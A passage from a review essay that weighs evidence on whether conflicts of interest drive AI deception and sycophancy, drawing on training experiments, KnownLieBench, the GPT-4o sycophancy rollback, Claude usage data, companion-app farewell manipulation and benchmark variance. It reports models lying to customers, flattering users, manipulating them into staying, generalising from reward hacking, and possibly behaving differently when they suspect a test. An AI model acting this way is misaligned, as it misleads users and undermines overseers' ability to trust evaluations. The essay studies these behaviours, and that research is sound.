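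The main weakness is that the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond. If they tell a simulated user to reward encouragement, the experiment can show that a model will find and exploit that preference, but not how many real people have it. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, but all these models are now old.

### Satisfaction, sales and truth

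Liang and colleagues later measured changes in honesty more precisely by testing Llama-3-8B, another small model, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The model advised shoppers who wanted a particular feature but could see only the products' prices. The model had private information about the cheapest product, which confirmed the feature, ruled it out or left it unspecified.

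| Private information about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The trained model said yes much more often in every case. Before training, it was 76 percentage points more likely to claim the feature when the product had it than when the product lacked it. After training, the gap was 30 points, so a shopper could still learn something from a yes, but much less than before.

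Training weakened the link between what the model believed and what it told shoppers, so it had not simply become confused about the products. Liang and colleagues estimated its beliefs from the probabilities it gave to the answers to a multiple-choice question, then compared them with its claims. Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the absolute correlation between the two, so it is 0 when claims follow beliefs perfectly or always contradict them, and 1 when the two are unrelated. Training raised the index by about 0.29. A systematic liar would score low, so the increase suggests that the model was making claims with less regard for whether they were true, which makes sense if the reward favoured a yes either way.

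In a broader set of scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, training increased several forms of misleading language, but the increases were roughly three to seven times smaller than in the marketplace.

If the conflict lies between immediate pleasure and later results, as in the earlier business-plan example, asking for the rating later should help. *RLHS* (2025), by several of the same researchers, tested this by showing raters a simulation of what would happen next before they rated the advice. In simulations of three advisory tasks and in experiments with people, training on these ratings gave users significantly better results than training on immediate ratings, and users remained highly satisfied. The improvement came from showing raters more of what the advice would lead to, without changing their values.

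Competition for customers could create similar pressure. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, a model wrote two pitches, 20 simulated customers chose between them, and training made the model more likely to write the winning one. A second method also trained the model to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

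False or misleading content usually increased, but often from a very low level. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose from 2.3 percent to at most 2.6 percent, or about three more pitches per thousand. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

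Success and dishonesty also did not always rise together. One method raised Qwen's rate of misrepresentation by more than half, but its pitches won hardly more often. On social media, Llama's posts became more popular while disinformation fell from 7.8 to as low as 5.5 percent. When real people were asked, 56 percent preferred a trained model's product descriptions, so the training taught it something about persuasion. But a pitch can also improve by becoming clearer or livelier, without becoming less honest. Rewarding sales should increase deception only where false claims sell better than anything true the model could write.

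### Rewarding the company's side

KnownLieBench, the customer-service benchmark described earlier, provides the closest test of a commercial stake. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, the benchmark's creators trained Llama-3.1-8B with two opposing sets of rewards. One favoured outcomes the company wanted, such as withholding a refund, and the other favoured giving customers what they were owed.

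They also tried rewards based on whether a judge had found a lie, and several ways of learning from the rewards. In the table, "imitation" means training on the best-scoring conversations, "comparison" means training on pairs of better and worse ones, and "live practice" means scoring new conversations during training. Each figure is the change in how often the model lied in new cases where it had a business reason to lie. The untrained model lied in about half of these cases.

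| Reward and method | Company's side | Honest side |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome, imitation | +1 point | −11 points |
| Final outcome, comparison | 0 | −5 |
| Judge's finding, imitation | +5 | −2 |
| Judge's finding, comparison | +8 | −1 |
| Final outcome, live practice | +2 | −2 |

Only the 11-point drop was statistically significant, with a 95 percent interval from −18 to −3. It is far enough from zero that it is unlikely to be luck, even as one of ten comparisons. Most of the other results were also in the expected directions.

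If rewards give a model something like a stake, rewarding it for keeping customers' money should make it lie more. The reply to the critic depends most on this result, because a clear increase would have linked commercial rewards to deception by a model that had passed a check of what the customer was owed. Because there was no clear increase, the evidence is weakest for commercial conflicts, the kind operators are most likely to create.

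This result is not strong evidence against the idea either. The training was small and changed only a limited set of added weights. Before this training, only 10 percent of the model's conversations ended in the outcome the company wanted, compared with 49 percent for the honest outcome, so the model had fewer company successes to learn from. The intervals include increases of up to 15 points. Even rewarding lies directly produced no clear rise, which suggests the training was too weak to teach much deception. But the result counts against the idea that any reward for a company's success will quickly produce a large increase, as the reward for satisfaction did in Liang and colleagues' experiment.

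Counting lies could also miss a change in how often they succeed. After imitation training with the judge's findings, the share of lies that succeeded in ordinary conversations without a business incentive rose from 41 percent to about 76. This happened whether the rewards favoured lying or honesty, so the increase probably came from the training conversations rather than from a stake in deceiving customers.

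### In the conversation or in the training?

A conflict of interest in the conversation can change a model's behavior without further training, as KnownLieBench's private note about costs did. When Liang and colleagues told assistants to represent both the user and an institution with its own interests, the rate of unsupported claims rose by about 26 points for both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

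But training determines what a model does with such a prompt. In Liang and colleagues' marketplace, with the same shoppers and products, changing the reward was enough to turn mostly honest answers into mostly false ones. So the better answer to the critic is that the basic conflict is between what training rewards and what serves the user. The conversation matters because it contains cues the model has learned to respond to, such as instructions and signs of what the user would like to hear.

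This could explain why a larger commission hardly changed the flight recommendations. Training may never have rewarded a model for treating a 20 percent commission differently from a 1 percent one, but it probably rewarded the model many times for following instructions.

If the conflict that matters is in the conversation, the same conversations should be risky for every model, and a researcher could identify them by scoring each one on the theory's dimensions. Removing the commission would remove the problem. If the conflict lies in training, two models can behave differently in the same conversation, and one of them may flatter a user when nobody stands to gain. To predict that, a researcher needs to know who rated the replies, what they could check and how soon they gave their ratings. The researcher can then ask, for any conversation, whether an honest reply would have looked worse to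 those raters than a misleading one when they rated it.

Even a full description of the rewards might not be enough to predict a model's behaviour, because learned behaviour can spread beyond the tasks that taught it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to exploit flaws in the rewards for coding tasks went on to misbehave more widely. A prediction based only on how training rewarded customer service could miss habits that a model picked up while writing code.

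Outsiders rarely know what rewards were used to train a model. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, points out that users can't inspect the training data or confirm that a system works in their interests. He argues that a company has a conflict of loyalty when satisfaction or engagement figures shape how it optimises an assistant, and that it can fail in its duty even if no user is harmed. That may be the right standard for judging the company, but the figures help predict deception only if they change which replies are rewarded in training. A company could test this by training two copies of a model, one with the figures and one without.

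## Observation of deployed assistants

In April 2025, OpenAI changed the rewards used to train ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using every week. Although the change wasn't planned as an experiment, it resembles the training studies at full scale, because users presumably asked similar questions before and after it.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which came out within days, attributes the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies to too much weight on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives more detail. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together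 they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The new version of GPT-4o reached all users by Friday 25 April. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user complained in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that the model called people brilliant, visionary and even "divine and chosen". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

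OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The other test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched it.

The user trial was unlikely to catch this problem. It compared thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of replies and usage patterns, which mostly measure whether people like the model. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well on those measures whether or not its replies help anyone. In the earlier business-plan example, this is like training on the approval column and then checking the result against the same column.

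The episode fits the idea that approval conflicts with users' later interests, but it can't show how much the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and didn't report how often the model was sycophantic before or after the update. It also reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

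OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when it uses feedback, to test for sycophancy before launches, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when user trials look good. The last promise matters most here because it means users' approval is no longer enough to justify a launch.

### Sycophancy rates by subject

The most detailed figures on sycophancy in ordinary use come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company sampled a million conversations from its consumer site in March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. Using an automatic classifier, it found that users in roughly 38,000 of these conversations were asking what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job.

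Another Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, graded the replies on whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. The last row of the table is an estimate derived from the other figures and a report by the Indian news site ThePrint that relationships came up about three times as often as spirituality.

| Subject | Share of guidance conversations | Conversations with sycophancy |
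|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 100% | 9% |
| Spirituality | About 4% | 38% |
| Relationships | 12% | 25% |
| Everything else | About 84% | About 5% |

Relationships therefore account for about a third of all sycophantic conversations. Anthropic suggests this is partly because users push back more when discussing relationships. They did so in 21 percent of those conversations, compared with 15 percent on average elsewhere. Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations with pushback and 9 percent of those without.

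But the extra pushback explains very little of the difference, so something else about relationship conversations probably matters more. If pushback had the same effect in every subject, the extra six percentage points of pushback would raise the sycophancy rate by only about half a point. For pushback to account for the whole 25 percent, Claude would have to be sycophantic in about 85 percent of the relationship conversations where users objected.

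It is also unclear how often Claude was wrong to give way. According to ThePrint, 38 percent of users added new details partway through to redirect Claude. Giving way may have been reasonable if those details were true, but a grader that reads only the transcript can't check them. Anthropic's staff verified only a small subset of the grades by hand. A grader from the same model family as the assistant may also share its blind spots and so accept flattering replies.

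The overall rate may not apply to other assistants, because people use them differently. According to Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026), an internal OpenAI document puts life advice at 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations, with nearly half of those about relationships. That would make relationship advice about 7 percent of all ChatGPT conversations, compared with 0.7 percent on Claude, although the two companies may define it differently. An employee gave the document to the *New York Times*. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that OpenAI researchers warned that the relationship advice can inflame emotions.

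### Would the theory have picked these subjects?

High stakes don't seem to be enough to make Claude sycophantic, which agrees with the experiments. Sycophancy seems likely in conversations about relationships because the user is often upset, wants support now and may regret a rash decision later, so approval conflicts with the user's later interests. The same conflict arises with health, money, parenting and legal trouble. Anthropic found people asking about medication doses, infant care and debt, and all these subjects belong to the group in which sycophancy averages about 5 percent.

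A better explanation is that the assistant can't check what the user tells it. In a conversation about a relationship, it has only one person's account. Anthropic describes Claude agreeing that the other person was in the wrong, or helping users interpret ordinary friendliness as romantic interest. With a tarot reading, there is nothing to check. Yang and colleagues similarly found that models gave way mostly on puzzles they could not solve themselves.

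But this explanation doesn't confirm the earlier prediction about information asymmetry, which concerned things the *user* can't check. In relationship advice, the user knows more than the assistant. The theory allows for asymmetry in either direction, but nobody used it to predict that an assistant would flatter people who know more than it does.

Spirituality's top ranking is also doubtful. ThePrint reports that Claude sometimes plays fortune teller and goes along with the predictions users want to hear. If someone asks for a horoscope for fun and doesn't believe it, the grader would still count the reply as sycophantic, even though it deceives nobody.

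Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar pattern with a different measure. They searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the assistant. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential for these harms in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

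About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms. The rate was about 5 percent for health and for society and culture, and below 1 percent for software development. About 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for false beliefs. These ratings are approximate. More than 95 percent were within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, but an error of one level can still confuse mild potential with moderate.

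In conversations with at least moderate potential for false beliefs, the assistant usually contributed by endorsing what the user already thought, and rarely by inventing facts. These beliefs were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling, which the assistant cannot check. This pattern supports the explanation based on what the assistant can verify, although it was also found after the fact.

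Anthropic has since tried to reduce sycophancy in relationship advice. It trained Claude Opus 4.7 on artificial conversations based on the ways real users push back. It then tested the model by giving it the first part of real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and less often on other subjects too. Many other things changed between the two versions, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the improvement.

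### Harm that users don't notice

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Ratings were lower than average when users had acted on the assistant's advice and showed signs, often by expressing regret, that this went against their own values. In a typical example, a user sent a partner a message written by the assistant and later said "it wasn't me".

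These ratings are the best evidence from real use that approval can conflict with a user's interests, and they suggest that users are poor at noticing when they are misled. But few people rate their conversations, and those who do may be unusual. The comparison is also between different conversations, so it doesn't show how the same user would have rated a more honest reply.

A company can also avoid passing users' preference for harmful replies on to its models. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 artificial messages designed to invite harmful answers. They used one of Anthropic's reward models to choose the best replies, and these were harmful about as often as replies chosen at random. The reward model didn't discourage harmful replies, but it didn't favour them the way users' ratings do.

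Users may not know how much they rely on an assistant's judgement. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 140,000 messages donated by 52 people and found that many were unaware of how often they treated a model as an authority on personal questions. Participants were unhappy about it once they saw the analysis. This kind of use increased between 2023 and 2026 in public collections of messages.

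Sharma and colleagues also saw an increase in potentially harmful conversations among those rated by users, particularly after May 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but users might also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people might have started leaving ratings. Researchers can't separate these possible causes using transcripts, because users, subjects and models weren't assigned at random.

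Deception is even harder to find in transcripts than sycophancy. KnownLieBench checked beforehand what the model knew, but nobody did this for the transcripts, so a grader can see that Claude praised a poor plan but not whether it internally represented the plan as poor. A successful lie may also leave no trace. If an assistant hides a commission from a traveller, who then thanks it and leaves, the transcript looks like good service.

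These studies also cover a company's own consumer app, which usually has no separate operator. They can therefore provide evidence about flattery, but almost none about assistants that work for a booking site or a shop.

### When users try to leave

Companies that make companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, have a clearer interest in keeping people chatting, because they earn money from subscriptions, extra features and advertising. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps reply when a user says goodbye.

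The researchers tested real apps with simulated users. GPT-4o wrote four messages in the style of a person chatting, and the researchers then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times with each app. Two people judged whether each reply used emotional manipulation to keep the user from leaving.

| App | Shows ads | Sells extra features | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
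| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31% |
| Character.ai | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to consider the public good as well as profit. De Freitas and colleagues expected it to behave better than the other five apps, which averaged 37.4 percent, and it did. A theory based on conflict of interest would predict roughly this result, but one app is a small comparison group, and Flourish also differs from the others in purpose and design. Chai fits the theory poorly, since it shows ads and sells extras but had the lowest rate of the five.

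Most of these replies weren't deceptive in the sense used here. In the most common kind, the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon, and in others it hinted at something interesting to come. The replies most likely to count as deceptive suggested that the chatbot would suffer if the user left, such as "I exist solely for you". They made up about a fifth of the manipulative replies and followed 8 percent of all farewells to the five apps. The audit can't show whether a company planned these replies. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character's description or the fiction in a model's training data could produce a clingy reply without any instruction to keep people talking.

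Companion chatbots can keep people talking by responding manipulatively when they say goodbye. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. When the chatbot replied with an ordinary farewell, they stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent another 0.2 messages. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent another 3.6 messages. Curiosity and anger explained the longer conversations, but enjoyment did not. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative farewell, and in about three quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave.

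In another experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say that they would stop using the app and speak badly of it. Needy and coercive replies had the largest effect. A company that wanted to keep customers for years should therefore avoid them. Yet about 13 percent of the manipulative replies in the audit used coercive language, such as a description of the character grabbing the user's arm. Either these companies value time in the app over long-term loyalty, or they haven't noticed these replies.

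### Advertising in ChatGPT

General-purpose assistants now have a similar source of income. OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. Under the original terms, people could avoid ads by paying for a Plus or Pro subscription, or by accepting fewer free messages each day (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026, *Monetizing Intelligence*). OpenAI chooses ads based on the content of a conversation, but states that the ads don't influence the answers. By the end of August, it reported that ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year.

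If OpenAI keeps its promise, an advertiser's money can't affect which product ChatGPT recommends. Wu and colleagues' simulated sponsorships don't test this, because they wrote the sponsors into the model's instructions. But even if every answer is impartial, another conflict of interest remains, because a company that shows ads between messages can earn more when people send more messages. That incentive could affect the model through decisions about which version to launch, since OpenAI said in 2025 that usage patterns were among the things it compares in user trials.

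Ji and colleagues cite research on how these ads affect users' trust. In one experiment, labelling an ad for a product that users had asked about made the assistant seem less neutral, so people trusted it less. In a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants, 27 percent said ads would make them less willing to use personalisation. Neither result shows whether advertising has changed the assistants' answers. To find out, researchers could ask the same shopping questions before and after a company starts to advertise, from accounts with and without ads, and count how often the assistant recommends that company.

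Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, searched OpenAI models' first replies in 279 shopping conversations for phrases that recommended something, qualified the advice or pushed the user towards a purchase. About 23 percent of the replies contained a recommendation and 39 percent contained a qualification such as "it depends". None contained a push such as "add to cart", even in a stricter sample of 56 people who clearly intended to buy. Tannenbaum concludes that the assistants behaved like advisers to the buyer rather than salespeople.

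The theory predicts this result when no seller is involved. The conversations date from 2023 to 2025, before the ads, so they are useful evidence only about an assistant without a commercial conflict. A search for sales phrases would also miss the kind of steering that Wu and colleagues found, since an assistant can favour a sponsor while sounding neutral. Tannenbaum, who works for a company that monitors how brands appear in AI answers, also uses the paper to promote specialised sales agents, and so has some interest in showing that ChatGPT sells badly.

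Newer data from the same company covers 383 shopping questions put to GPT-5.4 and Gemini in 2026. Neither model used pushy phrases when asked for recommendations, but when the question included a word like "buy" or "book", such phrases appeared in about 10 percent of GPT-5.4's answers and 14 percent of Gemini's. The models seem to have been following the user's wording. In a small test, GPT-5-nano proposed a next step in all five cases when told to act as a sales representative, compared with two of five as an ordinary assistant. It picked the right product equally often in both roles.

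### A conflict without harm

All these studies look for bad replies, but the breach of duty Lange describes can occur without one. His argument relies on the idea of a fiduciary, someone such as a trustee who has to act in another person's interest. A financial adviser who earns a commission on one fund has a conflict of interest even when that fund is the best one for the client.

Control over someone's interests isn't enough to create this kind of duty, since employers have that control over their employees without owing it. Lange also requires that one party undertake to act for the other, who reasonably relies on it. A company can make this undertaking through the design of its product. An assistant that seems attentive and concerned for the user invites the user to rely on it, and Lange holds that the duty can then apply even if the terms of service deny it. On this view, companies owe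 the most to users of companion apps, but they also owe this duty to someone who has used a general-purpose assistant for months and given it a lot of personal information.

Legal scholars still dispute whether online companies are fiduciaries at all. Some also regard fiduciary duties as only the terms that both sides would have agreed to if they had negotiated. Lange leaves open whether they are right. If they are, a company might escape the duty by telling users clearly what it earns and from whom.

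If Lange is right, however, the duty changes what counts as a solution, because fiduciary law requires someone with a conflict to eliminate it, neutralise it or stop the activity. Keeping ads out of ChatGPT's answers is an attempt to neutralise the conflict over what it recommends, but it doesn't address the conflict over how long people keep chatting.

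## Does the situation or the model explain more?

Describing the situation can help predict deception only if the situation affects behaviour across different models. If some models deceive in almost every situation and others in almost none, knowing which model a booking site uses would tell a traveller more than knowing whether the site earns commissions. Studies that test many models on the same cases can compare the influence of the model with that of the situation.

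In KnownLieBench, the model seems to explain more than the situation. When models had the same business reason to avoid paying and the customer started out suspicious, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 never lied, while DeepSeek V4-Pro lied in 53 percent of conversations. Models also differed in which areas of customer service they lied about most. Regrading three models' conversations with other judges changed the lying rates by 3 to 7 points on average, so the choice of judge probably doesn't explain the gap.

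Xu and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. The table shows how often five of their nine models deceived someone, with and without the passages meant to encourage deception.

| Model | Long tasks, neutral | Long tasks, tempted | Tool use, tempted | Coding, tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 3% | Nearly 100% | 55% | 40% |
| GPT 5.6-Sol | 2% | 48% | 37% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 22% | 99% | 81% | 22% |
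| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53% | 79% | 36% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58% | 83% | 36% | 64% |

A model's ordinary behaviour predicts its behaviour when tempted fairly well in the shorter tasks, tool use and coding, but poorly in long tasks. Across all nine models, the neutral and tempted rates correlate at 0.75 in tool use and 0.80 in coding, but at only 0.29 in long tasks. In long tasks, Grok 4.5 went from the second-lowest rate without temptation to the highest with it, while Claude Opus 5 went from the highest to the third-lowest.

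There is also little sign of a general tendency to deceive. The models' tempted rates in tool use and coding correlate at −0.17, so whether a model lies about a failed download barely predicts whether it will lie about a bug. Claude Sonnet 5, which is in both benchmarks, lied in under 2 percent of KnownLieBench conversations with a business incentive. Xu and colleagues use a broader definition of deception, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap between this rate and the 68 percent in their benchmark.

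### Splitting the variation

Analysis of variance divides the differences between these rates into a part due to the situation, a part due to the model, and a part due to models reacting differently to the same situation.

In the long tasks, the situation accounts for 67 percent of the variation in the rates and the model for 21 percent. The remaining 12 percent comes from the models' different reactions to temptation. The 18 rates, two for each model, average 59.1 percent overall, 31.3 percent without temptation and 87.0 percent with it. The last two averages each lie about 27.87 points from the overall average, so the situation's part of the variation is 18 × 27.87², or about 13,980. The total is about 20,770, the sum of the squared distances of all 18 rates from the overall average. The model's share is calculated the same way, using each model's average over its two rates.

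The KnownLieBench row below compares the honest control with the business incentive for the 16 models that have both figures. The incentive figures are for suspicious customers, while the control figures average all three levels of trust.

| Test | Situation | Model | Different reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnownLieBench | 39% | 31% | 29% |
| DecepEval, tool use | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| DecepEval, coding | 51% | 38% | 11% |
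| DecepEval, long tasks | 67% | 21% | 12% |

The situation has the largest share in every row, but in KnownLieBench the two parts that involve the model add up to more. Hardly any model lied in the control, so the models differed only once they had a reason to lie. Someone who knew about the incentive but not the model would guess the average rate of 24 percent and typically be wrong by about 20 points.

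These percentages depend heavily on what the researchers chose to test. If KnownLieBench had included only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the business incentive would have appeared to have almost no effect. A stronger temptation would increase the situation's share, unless it pushed every model so close to 100 percent that they could no longer differ. Xu and colleagues' added passages also contain instructions, so some of the effect attributed to the situation in the table is due to obedience.

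Chance matters too, especially in KnownLieBench, where each model had only eight cases per area in which the customer was owed something. Rerunning three models with the business incentive changed the rate in a single area by an average of 9 points. A model's average over eight areas should be steadier.

Even if the situation explains a large share of the variation, interdependence theory may not, because these comparisons are between having a temptation and not having one, whereas the theory's dimensions vary by degree. When researchers kept the temptation and changed only its degree, they often found little effect. In KnownLieBench, for example, the size of the commission and the customer's trust made little difference. The customer's wealth mattered more in a study by Wu and colleagues, but not for every model. DeepSeek-R1 recommended the sponsored flight 62 percentage points more often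 to well-paid customers than to poorly paid ones, and Gemini 3 Pro 57 points more often, while the difference for Claude 4.5 Opus was 2 points.

Differences in deception between models are harder to explain, and capability alone predicts them poorly. More capable models tended to deceive less in Xu and colleagues' tool-use tasks but slightly more in coding. In the flight experiments, larger models treated customers better in the Claude and Gemini families and worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. Closely related models sometimes behave alike, as Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 do in the table of rates, which suggests that shared training matters.

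### Other ways to classify the risk

If situations matter, interdependence theory still has to describe them more usefully than competing frameworks do. One competitor is the fraud framework that Xu and colleagues used to design their tests. Theories of human fraud consider outside conditions as well as whether a person is capable of fraud and can excuse it to themselves. Xu and colleagues kept only the outside conditions (pressure, incentive, opportunity and conflict between goals), so their framework doesn't account for differences between models either.

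The fraud scheme can predict deception even when both parties want the same thing. The security task with the stolen password is one such case, and interdependence theory gives no reason to expect a lie there. Xu and colleagues' tool-use results favour their own scheme on this point, since tension between goals increased deception in all nine models.

However, the fraud scheme doesn't include the victim's losses, so a $10 reward counts as equally tempting whether the victim loses $1 or $1,000. Gneezy's senders lied less when the receiver had more to lose, and many of the flight assistants promoted the expensive ticket less to customers who could least afford it. Interdependence theory can represent both results because its outcome matrix includes the other party's losses.

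Wu and colleagues based their tests on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that people in a cooperative conversation expect each other to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. They used these expectations to describe seven ways an assistant could favour a sponsor over the user. For example, hiding a sponsorship withholds information the user needs, and promoting a harmful loan is irrelevant to the user's real interests.

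Grice's rules can identify bad service that creates no false beliefs and does the user little harm. In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, a student asked for help with a maths problem, and the assistant's instructions encouraged it to promote a study service when the student needed one. Every model tried to solve the problem, but most also advertised the service. Gemini 3 Pro advertised it 31 percent of the time. An outcome matrix would show almost no conflict, since the student got an answer and could ignore the advertisement.

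The rules also show why ranking models from honest to dishonest can be misleading, since the order depends on which rule the researcher cares about. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight far less often than Grok 4.1 Fast did. But in the booking experiment, Claude almost always hid the sponsorship when it mentioned a sponsored flight, while Grok hid it in fewer than 40 percent of cases.

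Grice's rules don't predict when an assistant will break them, or which one it will break. Interdependence theory can at least partly predict this, because it implies that an assistant with a reason to mislead should break the rule whose violation the user is least able to notice. The two approaches therefore work better together, since researchers can use the theory to choose where to look and Grice's rules to decide what to look for in a reply.

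A third classification covers only sycophancy. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) call a reply sycophantic if it shifts towards a cue from the user, such as an opinion or a hint about what they want to hear, and the shift makes the reply less truthful, less careful or less complete.

In one example, a user complains that an academic adviser is overreacting and asks whether a paper's introduction is clear enough for a top conference. One reply praises the introduction but suggests checking whether it explains the problem clearly. Another says the adviser is probably too cautious and the introduction needs little more work. Both replies acknowledge the user's view, but only the second meets all three conditions, because it treats an open question as settled without justification.

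Li and colleagues classify sycophantic replies by target, mechanism and severity. They follow Du and colleagues in dividing targets into factual claims, judgements and emotions. The mechanism is the form the sycophancy takes, such as accepting a false premise or changing an answer under pressure. Severity covers the reply's possible consequences and how badly it distorts the truth. The classification is useful for describing sycophantic replies, but it can't predict them, because it starts only after someone has judged a reply sycophantic.

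If sycophancy requires a cue, it can occur only in situations where the user gives one. But the requirement proved hard to apply. Three people used the rules on 48 examples, and Li and colleagues measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.72 on whether the reply had become worse, but only 0.46 on whether the user had given a cue.

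### Do experts agree on what sycophancy is?

No classification can predict sycophancy well if researchers disagree about what it is. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 experts to rate 24 kinds of behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Although 94.3 percent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, the experts disagreed about which behaviours count as sycophantic.

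Ye and colleagues measured the consistency of the ratings with a statistic that has a maximum of 1. It was .960 for the experts' average ratings but only .184 for an individual expert's ratings. About 18 percent of the variation in individual ratings came from the experts' shared view of how the behaviours differed. The rest came from differences between experts and from noise.

The high score for the averages mostly reflects how many experts took part. The usual formula for the reliability of an average is:

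reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of raters and r is the reliability of one rater. With r at .184, the average of 106 raters' scores has a reliability of .960, but the average of three has only about .40. So if three experts graded replies by their own understanding of sycophancy, three other experts could reach quite different conclusions. Detailed instructions should help, and Li and colleagues' three graders had an agreement score of 0.67 on their final verdicts, although agreement and reliability aren't directly comparable here.

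The experts agreed most clearly that giving up a correct answer under pressure is sycophantic. They also counted replies that favoured the user's opinion as sycophantic, whether openly or by presenting information selectively (average ratings of 1.13 and 1.20). For behaviour directed at the user as a person, open praise or validation averaged 1.15, while subtler behaviour, such as a deferential tone or leaving out criticism that might hurt, averaged only 0.14. An assistant that spares a writer's feelings by not mentioning a weak plot may therefore count as sycophantic in one study and not in another.

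This disagreement also affects how models compare. Ye and colleagues note that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether models give in to challenges on factual questions, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests whether models protect users' self-image. The same models could therefore seem to support the theory on one benchmark and contradict it on the other.

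Research has also covered the kinds of sycophancy unevenly. Of the 70 papers Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 studied open agreement with a user's factual or logical mistakes, while only one studied subtle deference to a user's supposed abilities. Most of the evidence is therefore about the kind that seems to depend least on a conflict of interest. Models often give way on facts because they treat the user's opinion as evidence.

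Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy and criticised researchers for not studying how people perceive it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) has since addressed this. It separates perceived sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, and users don't dislike all three equally. A single sycophancy score could therefore combine behaviour users resent with behaviour they enjoy.

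Some American lawmakers would instead define sycophancy by its effects. Ye and colleagues cite a California bill that covers sycophancy likely to impair a user's autonomy or decisions. Such a definition is closer to what matters for users, but it would make interdependence theory harder to test. If a reply counts as sycophantic only when it harms the user, sycophancy conflicts with the user's interests by definition, so finding that conflict wouldn't support the theory. Researchers would do better to define the behaviour first and measure the harm separately.

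### When a model suspects a test

Almost all the experiments assume the model is responding to the customer or manager described in the prompt. A model that suspects a test may be responding to the tester instead. In the theory's terms, the tester would then replace the customer or manager as the other party in the outcome matrix. The imaginary customer can't lose a refund, while the tester probably knows the right answer and may have power over whether a company releases or retrains the model.

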